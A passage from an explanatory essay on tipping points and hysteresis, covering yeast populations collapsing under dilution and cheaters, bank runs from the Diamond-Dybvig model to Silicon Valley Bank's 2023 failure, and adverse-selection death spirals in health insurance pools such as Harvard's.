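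The researchers repeated this at eight dilution factors. At 250, every population survived. From 500 to 1,600, the outcome depended on the starting density. Above that, every population died. As dilution increased, the stable density fell and the tipping density rose until the two met and disappeared, as the stable state and the tipping point do in Granovetter's bell-curve crowd. This range is small when measured in doublings, since a population has to double 9.0 times a day to keep up with a dilution factor of 500 and 10.6 times at 1,600.

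Later studies give slightly different critical values. *Systematic analysis and optimization of early warning signals for critical transitions* (2023), which reanalysed the same data, uses 1,600. In a separate yeast experiment, *Rate of recovery from perturbations as a means to forecast future stability* (2018) found that populations held steady at 1,400 and died out at 1,600, and a model fitted to the measurements gave 1,505. The value is hard to measure precisely because populations near it change slowly and fluctuate more, so it takes longer to see whether they will survive.

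Lowering the dilution factor from 1,700 back to 1,500 saves a shrinking population only if its density is still above the tipping density for 1,500. If the population is already below that density, the dilution factor would have to fall much further, towards the 250 at which even sparse populations recovered.

### Slowing recovery as a warning

A salt shock can also wipe out a population well below the critical dilution factor. Dai and colleagues let cultures settle for four days at dilution factors between 250 and 825, then added salt for one day. Cultures at the low end recovered and those at the high end died out, although 825 is only about half the critical value.

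A manager would want some warning before a shock like that. In the T game, a few defectors took ten times as long to die out at T = 3.9 as at T = 3. Theory predicts the same slowing near any critical value of this kind, because the force that returns the system to equilibrium falls to zero there. The slowing also shows up in day-to-day fluctuations, so a manager can detect it without disturbing the system. Suppose a population that strays from its usual density loses half of the deviation by the next day, while new random disturbances keep arriving. Its deviations then fade over about 1.4 days. If it loses only 13% a day, they last about a week, and because new deviations add to old ones, the typical deviation is about 1.8 times as large.

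Dai and colleagues followed at least 46 yeast populations for five days at each dilution factor. Fluctuations in density began to grow at a factor of around 1,000, well before the critical value, and more than quadrupled relative to the average density. Beyond 1,200, the time over which one day's deviation predicted later deviations rose from less than two days to more than a week. Another proposed warning sign, a growing lopsidedness in the fluctuations, did not appear.

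Slowing recovery is a less reliable warning when more than one condition changes. In *Relation between stability and resilience determines the performance of early warning signals*, Dai, Korolev and Gore (2015) pushed some populations to collapse by raising the dilution factor by 10% a day and others by cutting their sucrose by 20% a day. Fluctuations grew before both collapses. Deviations also seemed to take longer to fade, but neither trend was statistically significant. The warning was also weaker when the safety margin shrank through loss of sucrose than when it shrank by the same amount through dilution.

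Recovery speed and safety margin are separate properties. In terms of the ball in the pit, recovery speed depends on how steep the walls are near the bottom, and the margin depends on how far away the rim is, so a pit can get narrower while its walls stay steep. In the researchers' model, when the environment could support fewer cells but dilution eased at the same time, the margin shrank while recovery got faster. Slow recovery, the usual warning sign, therefore became harder to see even though the population was in more danger. They give the example of a wild animal that is losing its habitat while people hunt it less. A sudden large change can also wipe out a population before any warning is visible.

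In a commentary with the same title as the 2012 paper, the physicist Kardar (2013) notes that microbes reproduce fast and that researchers can watch many copies of a population at once, but that laboratory populations are not exposed to changeable weather or to the many other species a natural population depends on. The mackerel states have one stock and one estimate a year, which ICES sometimes revises drastically. Researchers needed dozens of yeast populations under constant conditions to detect an increase from two days to a week in how long deviations last, and a fishery probably could not detect the equivalent in time.

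### What non-producers do to the safety margin

Sanchez and Gore (2013) added non-producers to this setup in *Feedback between Population and Evolutionary Dynamics*. The two strains glowed different colours, so the researchers could count each one. They first diluted four mixtures by a factor of 667 each day, and both the density and the share of producers rose and fell with no obvious pattern.

The pattern appeared in a plot of population density against the share of producers. In further experiments with 60 mixtures over five days and another 60 over eight days, the populations followed spirals on such a plot. When producers are plentiful, so is glucose, and non-producers grow faster because they don't use resources to make the enzyme. The share of producers falls until glucose runs short and the whole population shrinks. Producers then grow faster on the little glucose they keep, glucose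 becomes more available again, and the population recovers.

Populations on one side of a boundary in the plot spiral in to an equilibrium of about 57,800 cells per microlitre, of which 8.6% are producers. Populations on the other side die out. Their share of producers rises as they decline, because producers do better than cheaters there, but it rises too slowly to prevent extinction.

Without non-producers, the population settles at about 59,600 cells per microlitre, only 3% more than with them. But non-producers bring the population much closer to the boundary, as Sanchez and Gore showed by exposing populations at equilibrium to harsher dilution.

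| Change from the usual 667-fold dilution | Producers only | Producers and non-producers |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000-fold for one day | 6 of 6 survived | 0 of 6 survived |
| 1,739-fold from day 3 onwards | 6 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| 1,333-fold from day 2, then 1,739-fold from day 12 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

The one-day shock left about 370 cells in each culture, with or without non-producers. In the mixed cultures, only about 31 of these were producers, too few to feed the rest. Across ten strengths of shock, the mixed populations could withstand only about a fifth of what the all-producer ones could. The mixed populations resemble the fish farmers' lake with a maximum fine of 310 dollars, which looked healthy until the power cut.

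The last two rows of the table end in the same harsh environment, and a mixed population can live there if it gets there slowly. Ashwin and colleagues described how a system can tip when conditions change too fast, and this can happen here because both the equilibrium and the boundary move when dilution increases. According to Sanchez and Gore's model, a sudden increase in dilution to 1,739 moves the boundary past the population before the population has had time to adapt. A stop at 1,333 gives it ten days to reach a new equilibrium, from which it can survive the second step.

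The pure populations survived at 1,739, above the critical value that Dai and colleagues found, so the critical value evidently depends on the details of the culture. Non-producers do not always reduce a population's output. MacLean, Fuentes-Hernandez and colleagues (2010), in *A Mixture of “Cheats” and “Co-Operators” Can Enable Maximal Group Benefit*, found that some mixtures of producers and non-producers had higher output than producers alone. In Sanchez and Gore's experiment, however, output was a poor predictor of survival.

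### Bacteria driven to extinction by their own cheaters

Yeast producers recover when they are rare because they keep a little of what they make. Without such protection, cheaters can wipe out a whole population, as some do in the soil bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus*. When its food runs out, the cells gather into mounds, where some become hardy spores and many of the rest die. Cheating strains produce few spores on their own but more than their share when mixed with others. Fiegna and Velicer (2003), in *Competitive fates of bacterial social parasites*, put mixtures of cheating and normal strains through repeated rounds of starvation and regrowth. Depending on the strain, the cheaters persisted at a high share, died out, or caused the whole population to die out.

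An extinction of that kind can happen without any change in the environment. Cheaters gain share in each round until too few normal cells remain to form spores, and the next famine kills nearly all the cells. The lake declines in a similar way, but the fish farmers lose only their profit and can try again.

*Increased privatization of a public resource leads to spread of cooperation* (2024) reports that cooperation spread through a microbial population as the cells that made a shared product kept more of it. Separation into groups can also protect cooperation. In *Eco-evolutionary feedbacks can rescue cooperation in microbial populations* (2017), Moreno-Fenoll, Cavaliere and colleagues engineered bacteria that survive a lethal stress only with the help of a shared compound. They found that the collapse caused by cheaters can rescue cooperation when space limits mixing.

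Separating yeast into groups helps producers because groups with more producers grow faster, even though producers lose share within every group. Suppose two groups each start with 100 cells, one with 80% producers and the other with 20%. The first grows to 1,000 cells while its share of producers falls to 75%, and the second grows to 200 while its share falls to 15%. Across both groups, the share of producers rises from 50% to 65%. Competition among many lakes favoured an effective fine in the same way. A single well-mixed flask has no other groups to restock it with producers.

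### A model with people in place of yeast

Tu, Menegazzo and colleagues (2024), in *The role of the Allee effect in common-pool resource and its sustainability*, apply the Allee effect to a resource that people harvest, such as a fishery. The stock R is measured as a fraction of its natural maximum, and it shrinks by itself if it falls below a threshold A. Each unit of stock grows at a rate proportional to (R/A − 1)(1 − R), and the users remove a fraction ê of the stock in the same units of time. The stock holds steady where the two are equal. Growth per unit is fastest at R = (1 + A)/2, so the largest harvest rate that the resource can survive is

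ê = (1 − A)²/(4A).

Some users harvest moderately, at ê = 0.5, and others heavily, at ê = 1.5. Heavy harvesters always earn more, so under replicator dynamics everyone ends up harvesting heavily. With A = 0.1, the critical harvest rate is 2.03, so the resource can survive heavy harvesting by everyone. At that point, a stock above 32% of its maximum settles at 78%, while a smaller stock runs out. With A = 0.3, the critical rate falls to 0.41, so the resource would run out even if every user harvested moderately.

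Tu and colleagues conclude that a mild Allee effect can help sustain a resource that heavy harvesters would otherwise exhaust. This result probably comes more from their formula than from biology. Dividing R by A makes the stock grow faster when A is small, and at A = 0.1 its peak growth per unit is about twice that in their version without an Allee effect.

In a second version of their model, users know the threshold and become less likely to harvest heavily as the stock approaches it. With heavy harvesting at ê = 2.5 and A = 0.1, users who copy whoever earns more destroy the resource, while informed users can keep it at 69% of its maximum with about a third of them harvesting moderately. That fits the experiments in which groups that knew the threshold mostly avoided crossing it. But the model assumes that informed users hold back, whereas people in a real fishery might know the threshold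 and still leave the restraint to others. Once the stock falls below the threshold, it dies even though all the users in the model switch to moderate harvesting, just as a yeast population can disappear while its share of producers is rising.

Yeast has no foresight, so a population heading for the boundary does not change course as Tu and colleagues' informed users do. It also has no agreements, so it has nothing like a quota, a fine or an inspector. The strains differ in one gene, and the mix changes only because some cells leave more descendants than others. Replicator dynamics therefore describes yeast more literally than it describes fishing states. Ordinary yeast is a little more flexible than the laboratory strains suggest, because a cell that has the gene makes less of the enzyme when glucose is plentiful. This is the "facultative cheating" in the title of the 2009 paper.

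Yeast cells have no foresight and respond only to the sugar around them, so a population with plenty of sugar cannot collapse merely because its members expect it to. People can notice that a fish stock is recovering slowly and cut their catch before it collapses, but they can also guess what others are about to do and try to act before them.

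## Bank runs

A bank lends most of its customers' money for years at a time, yet lets them withdraw it whenever they like. This works only because few of them want their money on the same day. A saver who expects many others to withdraw has good reason to withdraw first, even if the bank's loans are sound, and if enough savers do so, the bank fails. *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983) presents the standard model of such a run, and *Banks and Liquidity Creation* (Diamond, 2007) works through it with numbers.

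### A promise that holds only if most people wait

A hundred people each have 1 to invest. The only investment available returns 2 if they hold it for two years and 1 if they sell it after one. A quarter of them will need their money after the first year, but nobody knows in advance who. Someone who invests alone therefore ends up with either 1 or 2.

A bank can pay more to people who need their money early. It collects the 100, invests it, and promises 1.28 to anyone who withdraws after one year. If only the 25 people in need withdraw, the bank sells 32 of its investments to pay them. The remaining 68 double to 136, which gives the 75 who waited 1.81 each. The average payment is 1.68, less than the 1.75 people would average by investing alone, but cautious people prefer the bank because the 25 in need get more. The bank can't check who needs the money, though, so it has to pay 1.28 to everyone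 who asks.

Suppose a share f of the depositors withdraws early, and let R be the two-year return. The bank sells 1.28f of its investments, the rest grows by a factor of R, and those who waited divide it. Each of them gets

R(1 − 1.28f)/(1 − f).

Waiting pays as long as this is more than 1.28, which means

f < (R − 1.28)/[1.28(R − 1)].

At R = 2 the right-hand side is 0.72/1.28, or 56%, which is the tipping point. Everyone who can wait does better to wait below this point and to withdraw above it. The table shows what a person who waits receives, including when investments return less than the bank expected.

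| Share withdrawing early | R = 2 | R = 1.5 | R = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.81 | 1.36 | 1.27 |
| 30% | 1.76 | 1.32 | 1.23 |
| 40% | 1.63 | 1.22 | 1.14 |
| 50% | 1.44 | 1.08 | 1.01 |
| 60% | 1.16 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| 80% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tipping point | 56% | 34% | none |

At R = 2 there are two stable equilibria. In one, only the 25 people in need withdraw. In the other, everyone withdraws, so the bank sells all its assets for 100, pays 1.28 to each of the first 78 people in the queue and has almost nothing left for the other 22. The depositors receive 100 in total instead of 168, and they would all have done better to invest alone.

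If R falls to 1.5, the good equilibrium still has 25 people withdrawing and the rest waiting, but the bank can survive only 9 needless withdrawals instead of 31. At R = 1.4 the formula gives a tipping point of 23%, which is less than the quarter who must leave anyway. Those who wait would get 1.27 even if nobody panicked, which is less than they would get by withdrawing, so they withdraw too. The good equilibrium disappears at an R of about 1.41, so a fall from 1.42 to 1.41 cuts the average depositor's payment from 1.29 to 1.00.

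A low return is dangerous here mainly because the bank has already promised a set payment for early withdrawals. By Diamond's formula, a bank that knew from the start that R would be 1.4 would promise only 1.13, and its tipping point would be 59%. Smaller promises are generally safer. At R = 2, promising 1.10 raises the tipping point to 82%, and promising 1 removes the risk of a run, but then depositors might as well invest on their own.

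Diamond and Dybvig thought that "almost anything" could tip depositors from one equilibrium to the other, including sunspots if people believed in them. Diamond's example is a newspaper story that a bank is in trouble. Readers who know the story is false may still withdraw, because they expect other readers to believe it. He also recommends a large lobby, since a queue that reaches the street may look like a run to people walking past. Once a run is over, better news about the return on the bank's investments does not help, because the bank has already sold them.

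### Suspending withdrawals and insuring deposits

A bank can prevent a run by announcing that it will stop paying after 25 withdrawals. Everyone who can wait then knows that 68 units will stay invested and that waiting will pay them 1.81 each. Nobody has a reason to run, so the bank never has to carry out the threat. Diamond and Dybvig show that any limit between 25% and the tipping point works. At R = 1.5 this is a narrow range, from 25% to 34%, and at R = 1.4 no limit works.

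Suspending withdrawals also works only if the bank can predict how many people will need their money. If 30 people need their money and the bank closes after 25 withdrawals, five of them go without. American banks often suspended withdrawals before 1933, and their customers disliked it enough to press for a better system.

Deposit insurance removes the bad equilibrium by making the payment for waiting independent of what other depositors do. The government guarantees 1.28 to those who withdraw early and 1.81 to those who wait. A depositor who can wait then gets more by waiting, even if the other 99 withdraw early, so nobody who can wait runs. If everyone ran anyway, the bank would owe 128 and have 100. In Diamond and Dybvig's version, the government would then tax 0.28 back from each person who had withdrawn, leaving them with 1, while anybody who had waited would get 2. Because nobody runs,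 the government never has to collect this tax, just as the authorities never have to collect the reliable 300-dollar fine on the fish farmers' lake. A private insurer could not make the same promise without holding large reserves, because it cannot tax.

The guarantee costs the government nothing only while the bank is sound. At R = 1.4, insured depositors don't run, but the bank ends up with 95 to cover promises of 136, and the government has to pay the other 41. Diamond and Dybvig avoided this problem by assuming a riskless investment. They noted that if bank managers could choose riskier investments without being observed, deposit insurance would affect their choice, and regulation would probably have to accompany the insurance.

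Martin, Puri and Ufier followed the daily balances of individual accounts at a failing bank. Uninsured customers left after bad regulatory news, and deposit insurance reduced the outflow. But insurance also let the bank go on collecting deposits. The bank raised the interest it paid on fixed-term deposits, and new insured money replaced most of the uninsured money that had left.

### How small differences in information select one equilibrium

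The model with R = 2 has two equilibria and does not predict which will occur. Global games, a branch of game theory, often remove this ambiguity. Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme introduced them in 1993, Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin applied them to speculative attacks on currencies in 1998, and Itay Goldstein and Ady Pauzner applied them to bank runs in 2005.

If depositors can't observe R exactly, each may have a private estimate that is off by up to 0.02 in either direction. Anyone whose estimate is below 1.41 withdraws, whatever she thinks the others will do. A depositor whose estimate is 1.42 would find waiting slightly better on her own information. But she knows that about a third of the others who could wait have estimates below 1.41 and will withdraw, which is far more than the bank can withstand at R = 1.42, so she withdraws too. A depositor with an estimate of 1.43 must then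 expect those at 1.42 to withdraw, and the same reasoning continues to higher estimates. This cascade resembles the one in Granovetter's crowd, but it happens in the depositors' reasoning before anyone has gone to the bank.

The cascade stops because a healthier bank can survive more withdrawals. The depositor on the borderline expects everyone with a lower estimate to withdraw and everyone with a higher one to wait. She doesn't know how her own estimate ranks, so she considers every number of withdrawals from 25 to 100 about equally likely. On average, withdrawing then earns 1.24 and waiting earns 0.45 × R, so if she cares only about the average amount, the two choices are equally good at R = 2.77. A similar argument works downwards from banks so healthy that they could sell their loans at full value and pay everyone, and it ends at the same value of R.

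So there is one critical value of the bank's health, 2.77. Slightly above it, everyone who can wait does and receives about 2.50, while slightly below it, everyone runs and the average depositor gets 1. This holds however small the private errors are, as long as they exist. If all the depositors saw exactly the same R and knew that they did, both equilibria would exist again.

Diamond's bank has R = 2, which is below the critical value, so its promise of 1.28 is too high when depositors have this kind of information. Reducing the early payment to 1.10 lowers the critical value to 1.60. In Goldstein and Pauzner's model, a bank that accounts for the risk of a run therefore promises less than it would if runs were impossible, but still more than people could get on their own.

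Any bank with R between 1.41 and 2.77 fails, even though it could pay depositors more than the early withdrawers get if they all waited. Its weakness determines that it, rather than a stronger bank, suffers a run, and the run destroys it. In this range, there is therefore no simple answer to whether panic or bad management causes the failure.

### Runs in the laboratory

Real bank runs mix rumours with bad loans. *Experimental Evidence of Bank Runs as Pure Coordination Failures* (Arifovic, Jiang and Xu, 2011) studies runs without the bad loans. The experiment had eight sessions of ten students each, held in Burnaby, Winnipeg and Beijing. In every round, each student had 1 experimental dollar in a bank and chose to withdraw it or wait. Nobody needed the money early. The long-term return was always 2, and the early payment changed every ten rounds. When the early payment was higher, more students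 had to wait for waiting to earn more than withdrawing.

| Early payment | Share who must wait for waiting to pay | Sessions without a run | Undecided | Sessions with a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 to 1.18 | 10% to 30% | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.33 | 50% | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.54 | 70% | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| 1.67 | 80% | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| 1.82 | 90% | 0 | 0 | 8 |

The players had the same investment throughout, so doubts about its quality can't have caused the runs. Runs also depended on the share of players who had to wait, whereas the sunspot idea suggests they could start at any share. They never took hold when that share was 50% or less, and were the only outcome to take hold when it was 80% or more. In Diamond's example, 44 of the 75 people who can wait must do so. That is 59%, which falls between the level where no session had a run and the level where most did.

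At 70% the outcome depended partly on luck. One session in Canada began with eight of the ten players waiting and fell to two, while another began with six and rose to eight. The outcome also depended on which levels the players had already faced. The four sessions that came to 70% from easier levels began with six to eight players waiting, although three of them then slid into a run. Of the four that came from harder levels, three had a run from the start. Arifovic, Jiang and Xu (2013), the published version of the study, describes this path dependence as persistent and reports switches from one equilibrium to the other while all payoffs stayed fixed.

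An earlier model of learning had predicted that runs would begin once the required share passed 50%, the level at which waiting stops being risk dominant. The students avoided runs at higher shares than this, probably because they were more willing to try waiting than to give it up. They tried waiting 8% of the time when withdrawing had paid better in the previous round, and 32% of the time when they couldn't tell which had paid better. When waiting had paid better, they withdrew only 1% of the time.

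The students in the experiment played for at most 40 Canadian cents a round and had 70 rounds in which to learn, whereas most savers experience a bank run at most once. The experiment also left out some conditions that make runs more likely. *Bank runs as coordination failures* (Garratt and Keister, 2009) found that runs were rare when players knew how many people would have to withdraw, but frequent when that number was random. When the number is random, a long queue may mean panic or just an unusually large number of people who need cash. Arifovic and colleagues cite an experiment by Schotter and Yorulmazer in which even limited deposit insurance made runs less severe.

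### Silicon Valley Bank, March 2023

Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian bank for technology start-ups and their investors, tripled in size between 2019 and 2021. It put much of the new money into long-term bonds, mainly government-backed mortgage securities. These carried little risk of default, but their market price falls when interest rates rise. According to *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*, part of the Federal Reserve's review of the failure, securities made up 55% of the bank's assets, compared with 25% at other large banks. The bank intended to hold 78% of these securities, about $91 billion, to maturity. Those had an average duration of 6.2 years, so each one-percentage-point rise in interest rates reduced their market value by roughly $5.6 billion.

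Accounting rules let the bank keep valuing these bonds at the price it had paid, as long as it held on to them. Its main capital ratio was therefore 12%, two percentage points above the average for large banks. But 94% of its deposits were above the US government's insurance limit of 250,000 dollars per customer, compared with 41% at other large banks. More than half of its deposits belonged to companies funded by venture capital, which tended to hear the same news from the same investors. Diamond had suggested that banks protect themselves by taking deposits from people who do not share a source of information.

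On 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it had sold 21 billion dollars of other securities at an after-tax loss of 1.8 billion and hoped to raise 2.25 billion in new capital. The table compares the run that followed with two from 2008, using the Federal Reserve's figures.

| Bank | Withdrawals (billion dollars) | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Wachovia, 2008 | about 10 | 8 days |
| Washington Mutual, 2008 | 19 | 16 days |
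| Silicon Valley Bank, 9 March 2023 | over 40 | 1 day |
| Silicon Valley Bank, 10 March 2023 | over 100 more expected | 1 day |

Withdrawals over the two days would have totalled about 85% of the bank's deposits. The bank did not have enough cash or collateral to pay them, and regulators closed it on the morning of 10 March. It had not tested in the previous year whether it could borrow from the Federal Reserve in an emergency. The Federal Reserve doubts that better preparation would have saved the bank, but thinks it could have made the failure more orderly.

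The FDIC (2026), which insures American deposits, studied individual transactions at Silicon Valley Bank and two banks that failed soon after it, Signature and First Republic. It called the runs on these banks the fastest in US history. Customers with insured balances generally kept their money in, as Diamond and Dybvig's theory predicts, while those with large uninsured balances were far more likely to withdraw. At Silicon Valley Bank, the largest depositors had at least 49 million dollars each, so insurance covered about half a per cent of their money or less. They held 39% of all deposits, and 74% of them ran, Banking Dive reported. When so few customers hold so much, a run can happen without thousands of people withdrawing.

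According to the same study, the bank lost 50% of its deposits. The Federal Reserve's figure of 85% is higher because it includes withdrawals due on the second day, most of which the closure prevented. Regulators then guaranteed all deposits at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature in full. In the model, this ends a run at once, but withdrawals continued at these two banks, as Investment Executive's *Lessons from a modern run on the bank* notes, possibly because customers did not know what would happen to the temporary banks that now held their money. Insurance in place before a run gives depositors a reason to stay, but customers who have already moved their money need a reason to return. The guarantee seems to have worked better at other banks. The GAO, which audits the US government for Congress, found that outflows from banks outside the largest 25 slowed within a week and stabilised in the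 next, although it could not say what would have happened without the guarantee.

### Were the failed banks already weak?

Silicon Valley Bank had lost a lot of money before its depositors ran, which is typical of banks that fail. *Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) uses the accounts of about 37,000 American commercial banks, most of those that operated from 1863 to 2024. Over 5,000 of them failed. The failed banks had usually suffered growing losses for some time, had less and less capital, and relied increasingly on expensive borrowed money. Simple measures from their published accounts predict the failures well. Luck (2025) adds that failures with runs were as predictable as those without.

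This fits poorly with the idea that almost anything can bring down a sound bank. If such failures were common, many banks with decent assets should have failed without warning. The Cato Institute summary *Why Do Banks Fail* finds that less than 15% of bank failures before deposit insurance had all the marks of a pure panic. The assets of failed banks also sold for so little that most of these banks were probably insolvent before their depositors ran.

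Defenders of the panic account can answer that counting only failures leaves out the runs that banks survived, and so understates the value of defences against panic. Correia, Luck and Verner (2026) agree in *Bank Failures* that strong banks suffered runs too, but these banks usually survived because they suspended withdrawals, borrowed from other banks, found new shareholders or showed publicly that they were sound. The three researchers conclude that runs rarely kill healthy banks. But the same evidence equally means that healthy banks needed rescuing from a bad equilibrium, and that the defences in Diamond and Dybvig's model worked.

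The low recoveries are also weaker evidence of insolvency than they seem, because a forced sale destroys value. Suppose Diamond's bank keeps 32 in cash for the 25 people in need and can sell the other 68 at only half of what it paid. In a run it has 66 to pay claims of 128, or 52%, although it would have met every promise if the other depositors had waited. Someone who saw only the 52% would conclude that the bank had been insolvent. The published version of the long study, *Failing Banks* (2026), allows for this by calling most of the banks insolvent "barring large value destruction of receiverships". That conclusion depends on how much value the receivers destroyed, which can't be measured directly because nobody can observe what the same loans would have paid if the bank had stayed open.

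A predictable run can still destroy a bank that could have paid. In a global game, runs happen only when the bank's health is below a critical value, so its accounts would predict them well, but the bank could have paid if its health was between 1.41 and 2.77. The record is evidence against runs on banks in excellent health with little to trigger them. In the experiments, too, no group of students ran when waiting was safe enough.

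If nearly all the failed banks were doomed, deposit insurance saves few of them and mainly affects when they close. Luck finds that before the FDIC existed, depositors often set the closing date by running, and that afterwards supervisors almost always chose it. Silicon Valley Bank, which had few insured deposits, was again closed by a run. Its supervisors had spent more than seven months drafting an agreement that would have required it to fix its risk management, but the bank failed before they delivered it.

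## Health insurance pools that lose their healthy members

Depositors left Silicon Valley Bank because others were leaving. Departures from a health insurance pool also lead to more departures, but they do so by raising the price. If an insurer charges everyone the same price, that price has to cover its members' average medical costs. People who expect high costs are more eager to buy than people who expect low ones, a tendency economists call adverse selection. When healthy members leave, the average cost of the remaining members rises and the insurer raises its price, which may drive out the next healthiest.

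Suppose an insurer serves 300 people. Each year, 100 healthy people cost it 100 dollars each, 100 people in a middle group cost 200 each, and 100 sick people cost 300 each. With a government subsidy, the healthy will pay at most 210, the middle group 260 and the sick 400. If everyone buys, the average cost is 200, so an insurer that only covers its costs charges 200, which everyone is willing to pay. The government then cuts the subsidy by 15 dollars, which lowers the most each person will pay by 15. Each year the insurer charges the average cost of the previous year's members.

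| Year | Price | Most that each group will pay (healthy, middle, sick) | Who buys | Average cost of the buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | 200 | 210, 260, 400 | Everyone | 200 |
| First year after it | 200 | 195, 245, 385 | Middle and sick | 250 |
| Second year | 250 | 195, 245, 385 | Sick | 300 |
| Third year | 300 | 195, 245, 385 | Sick | 300 |
| Subsidy restored | 300 | 210, 260, 400 | Sick | 300 |

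A subsidy cut of 10 dollars would have caused no one to leave, because the healthy would still have paid 200 dollars. The cut of 15 dollars starts a cascade that leaves 200 people uninsured. The sick stay insured, but each is 115 dollars a year worse off, 15 from the smaller subsidy and 100 from the higher price. The insurer loses 15,000 dollars over the first two years because it charges each member 50 dollars less than the average cost of covering them.

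### Why the price stays high

With the subsidy restored, prices of 200, 250 and 300 are all equilibria, because each equals the average cost of the people willing to pay it. The pool ends up at 200 if last year's price was at most 210, at 250 if it was between 210 and 260, and at 300 if it was between 260 and 400. A pool that has reached 300 therefore stays there. The government could bring everyone back by raising the subsidy another 40 dollars. The middle group would return in the first year and the healthy group in the second. The price would then fall to 200, and the extra 40 dollars would no longer be needed.

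An insurer could also end the problem by itself. If it charged 205 dollars, all 300 people would buy and it would earn 1,500 dollars a year. But below 300 dollars, it avoids a loss only at prices from 250 to 260 and from 200 to 210. At 280 only the sick buy, and it loses 20 dollars on each of them. At 230 the middle group joins, but the average member costs 250, so the insurer loses 4,000 dollars. An insurer that lowers its price a little at a time will lose money and probably raise it again.

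*How Initial Conditions Can Have Permanent Effects* (Scheuer and Smetters, 2018) shows that the equilibrium a pool reaches can depend on what insurers know. If they know exactly how much each person costs to insure and is willing to pay, competition leads to the equilibrium with the lowest price. If they know only what their current members cost, the pool can remain at an equilibrium with a higher price. Scheuer and Smetters think the second case is closer to American health insurance. Insurers there can usually change their prices only once a year and must justify large increases to regulators, so an insurer that cut its price too far could not easily raise it again.

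The evidence comes from the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 law that created marketplaces where Americans without employer insurance can buy their own. When the marketplaces opened in late 2013, the federal website and several state websites barely worked, and sick people were presumably the most willing to keep trying. A year later, the average cost per member was 51% higher than at the end of 2013 in states with bad websites and unchanged in states whose websites worked. By mid-2016, it had risen 105% in states that used the federal website, 73% in states whose own websites had failed, and only 10% in states whose own websites had worked.

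The gap long outlasted the website failures, which is consistent with hysteresis. But the states with bad websites also let more people sign up outside the normal season, often after they fell ill. Those sign-ups would keep costs high every year, even with only one equilibrium.

Scheuer and Smetters also used 2010 data on medical spending to calculate whether a market without subsidies or fines would have several equilibria. The answer depends on how much people dislike risk. If their risk aversion is 3 on the usual scale, only the costliest 5% are insured, and if it is 5, there is a stable equilibrium with more than half of the population insured. At 4 there are two stable equilibria, one with the costliest 5% insured and another with 20% to 25% insured, and the tipping point between them is somewhere between 10% and 20%. Economists' estimates of risk aversion are not precise enough to determine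 which case applies.

### Harvard's generous plan

In the early 1990s Harvard University offered its employees one generous health plan, with a wide choice of doctors, and five cheaper plans with a narrower choice. About 20% of the insured employees were in the generous plan, a share that stayed stable from 1992 to 1994. Harvard paid about 80% of the plan's premium, so when the premium rose by $100, an employee paid about $20 more.

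To close a deficit in its benefits budget, Harvard began in 1995 to contribute the same amount whichever plan an employee chose, so employees paid the full difference in price between plans. Cutler and Reber (1998) tracked the effects in *Paying for Health Insurance*. The table shows employees with family cover who faced the new rule from 1995. Amounts are in 1995 dollars, and the second column is for those earning $45,000 to $70,000.

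| Year | Extra cost to the employee of the generous plan | Share of employees in it | Its full premium | Average premium of the cheaper plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 519 | 25% | 6,395 | 6,227 |
| 1995 | 1,017 | 21% | 6,238 | 5,395 |
| 1996 | 2,167 | 14% | 7,251 | 5,281 |
| 1997 | Plan discontinued | | | |

Two unions, representing about 3,000 of the 10,000 full-time employees, did not accept the new rule until 1996. Few of their members left the plan in 1995 but many left in 1996, so the rule very likely caused the departures.

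Employees who left the plan when the new rule took effect were on average four years younger than those who stayed. Those who left at the end of 1995 had cost 20% less than the average member that year, and those who stayed had cost 11% more. The insurer, Blue Cross/Blue Shield, lost money on the plan in 1995, raised the premium by 16%, and lost money again in 1996. By then only 8% of employees were in the plan, and Harvard and the insurer agreed to end it.

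Cutler and Reber estimate the loss at 2% to 4% of Harvard's previous spending on insurance, or 100 to 165 dollars a year per insured worker. This is the value of the choice that employees lost, minus the cost of the plan's extra services. They get the lower figure by including the slightly less generous options that three of the other insurers then introduced, which attracted 7% of employees in 1997. Harvard gained more than the amount of this loss, because competition reduced its premiums by 5% to 8%. But most of that saving came from the insurers' profits, so the reform was a loss for society as a whole.

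The old subsidy had been close to right. Cutler and Reber estimate that the generous plan cost about 550 dollars a year more per family than the others for equally healthy families, and employees had been paying 472 dollars more. After the reform, employees who chose the plan also paid for the poorer health of the others in it.

Cutler and Reber give a condition for such a plan to be stable. When its healthiest member leaves, the premium rises, and the next healthiest must value the plan enough more than the one who left did to stay at the higher premium. Harvard's new rule made this condition harder to meet because employees paid the whole increase instead of a fifth of it. The university never went back to the old rule, so its experience does not show whether the plan would have recovered if it had.

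### Most pools shrink without disappearing

Harvard's plan is famous partly because it is unusual. Economists call such collapses death spirals, and the standard objection to talk of them is that adverse selection usually leaves a market too small but rarely destroys it. In the textbook model that the economists Liran Einav and Amy Finkelstein set out in 2011, demand and average cost are straight lines that cross once. The healthiest people go without insurance that would be worth more to them than it costs to provide, while the rest remain insured at a somewhat higher price.

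The outcome depends on the strength of the feedback. Suppose that each 10-dollar increase in price drives away enough healthy people to raise the average cost of the remaining members by 4 dollars. After a first 10-dollar increase, the insurer has to add 4 dollars, then 1.60, then 64 cents, and so on, and the price ends up about 17 dollars higher in total. If each 10-dollar increase instead raised the average cost by 11 dollars, the price would keep rising until the feedback weakened or no healthy members were left.

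The three-group pool would lose fewer people if the middle group valued insurance more. If that group's limit were 290 dollars instead of 260, the cut would drive out only the healthy, and the price would stop rising at 250 dollars. Restoring the subsidy would still not bring the healthy back, since their limit would be 210 dollars, so a partial loss can be as hard to reverse as a full one.

A pool can also lose many of its members without collapsing completely. In 1993 New Jersey opened a programme for people buying their own insurance that limited how much insurers could vary prices by age and health. Enrolment fell from 186,130 at the end of 1995 to 84,968 at the end of 2001, while premiums rose by 200% to 300%, according to a study that Scheuer and Smetters cite.

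### What holds a pool together

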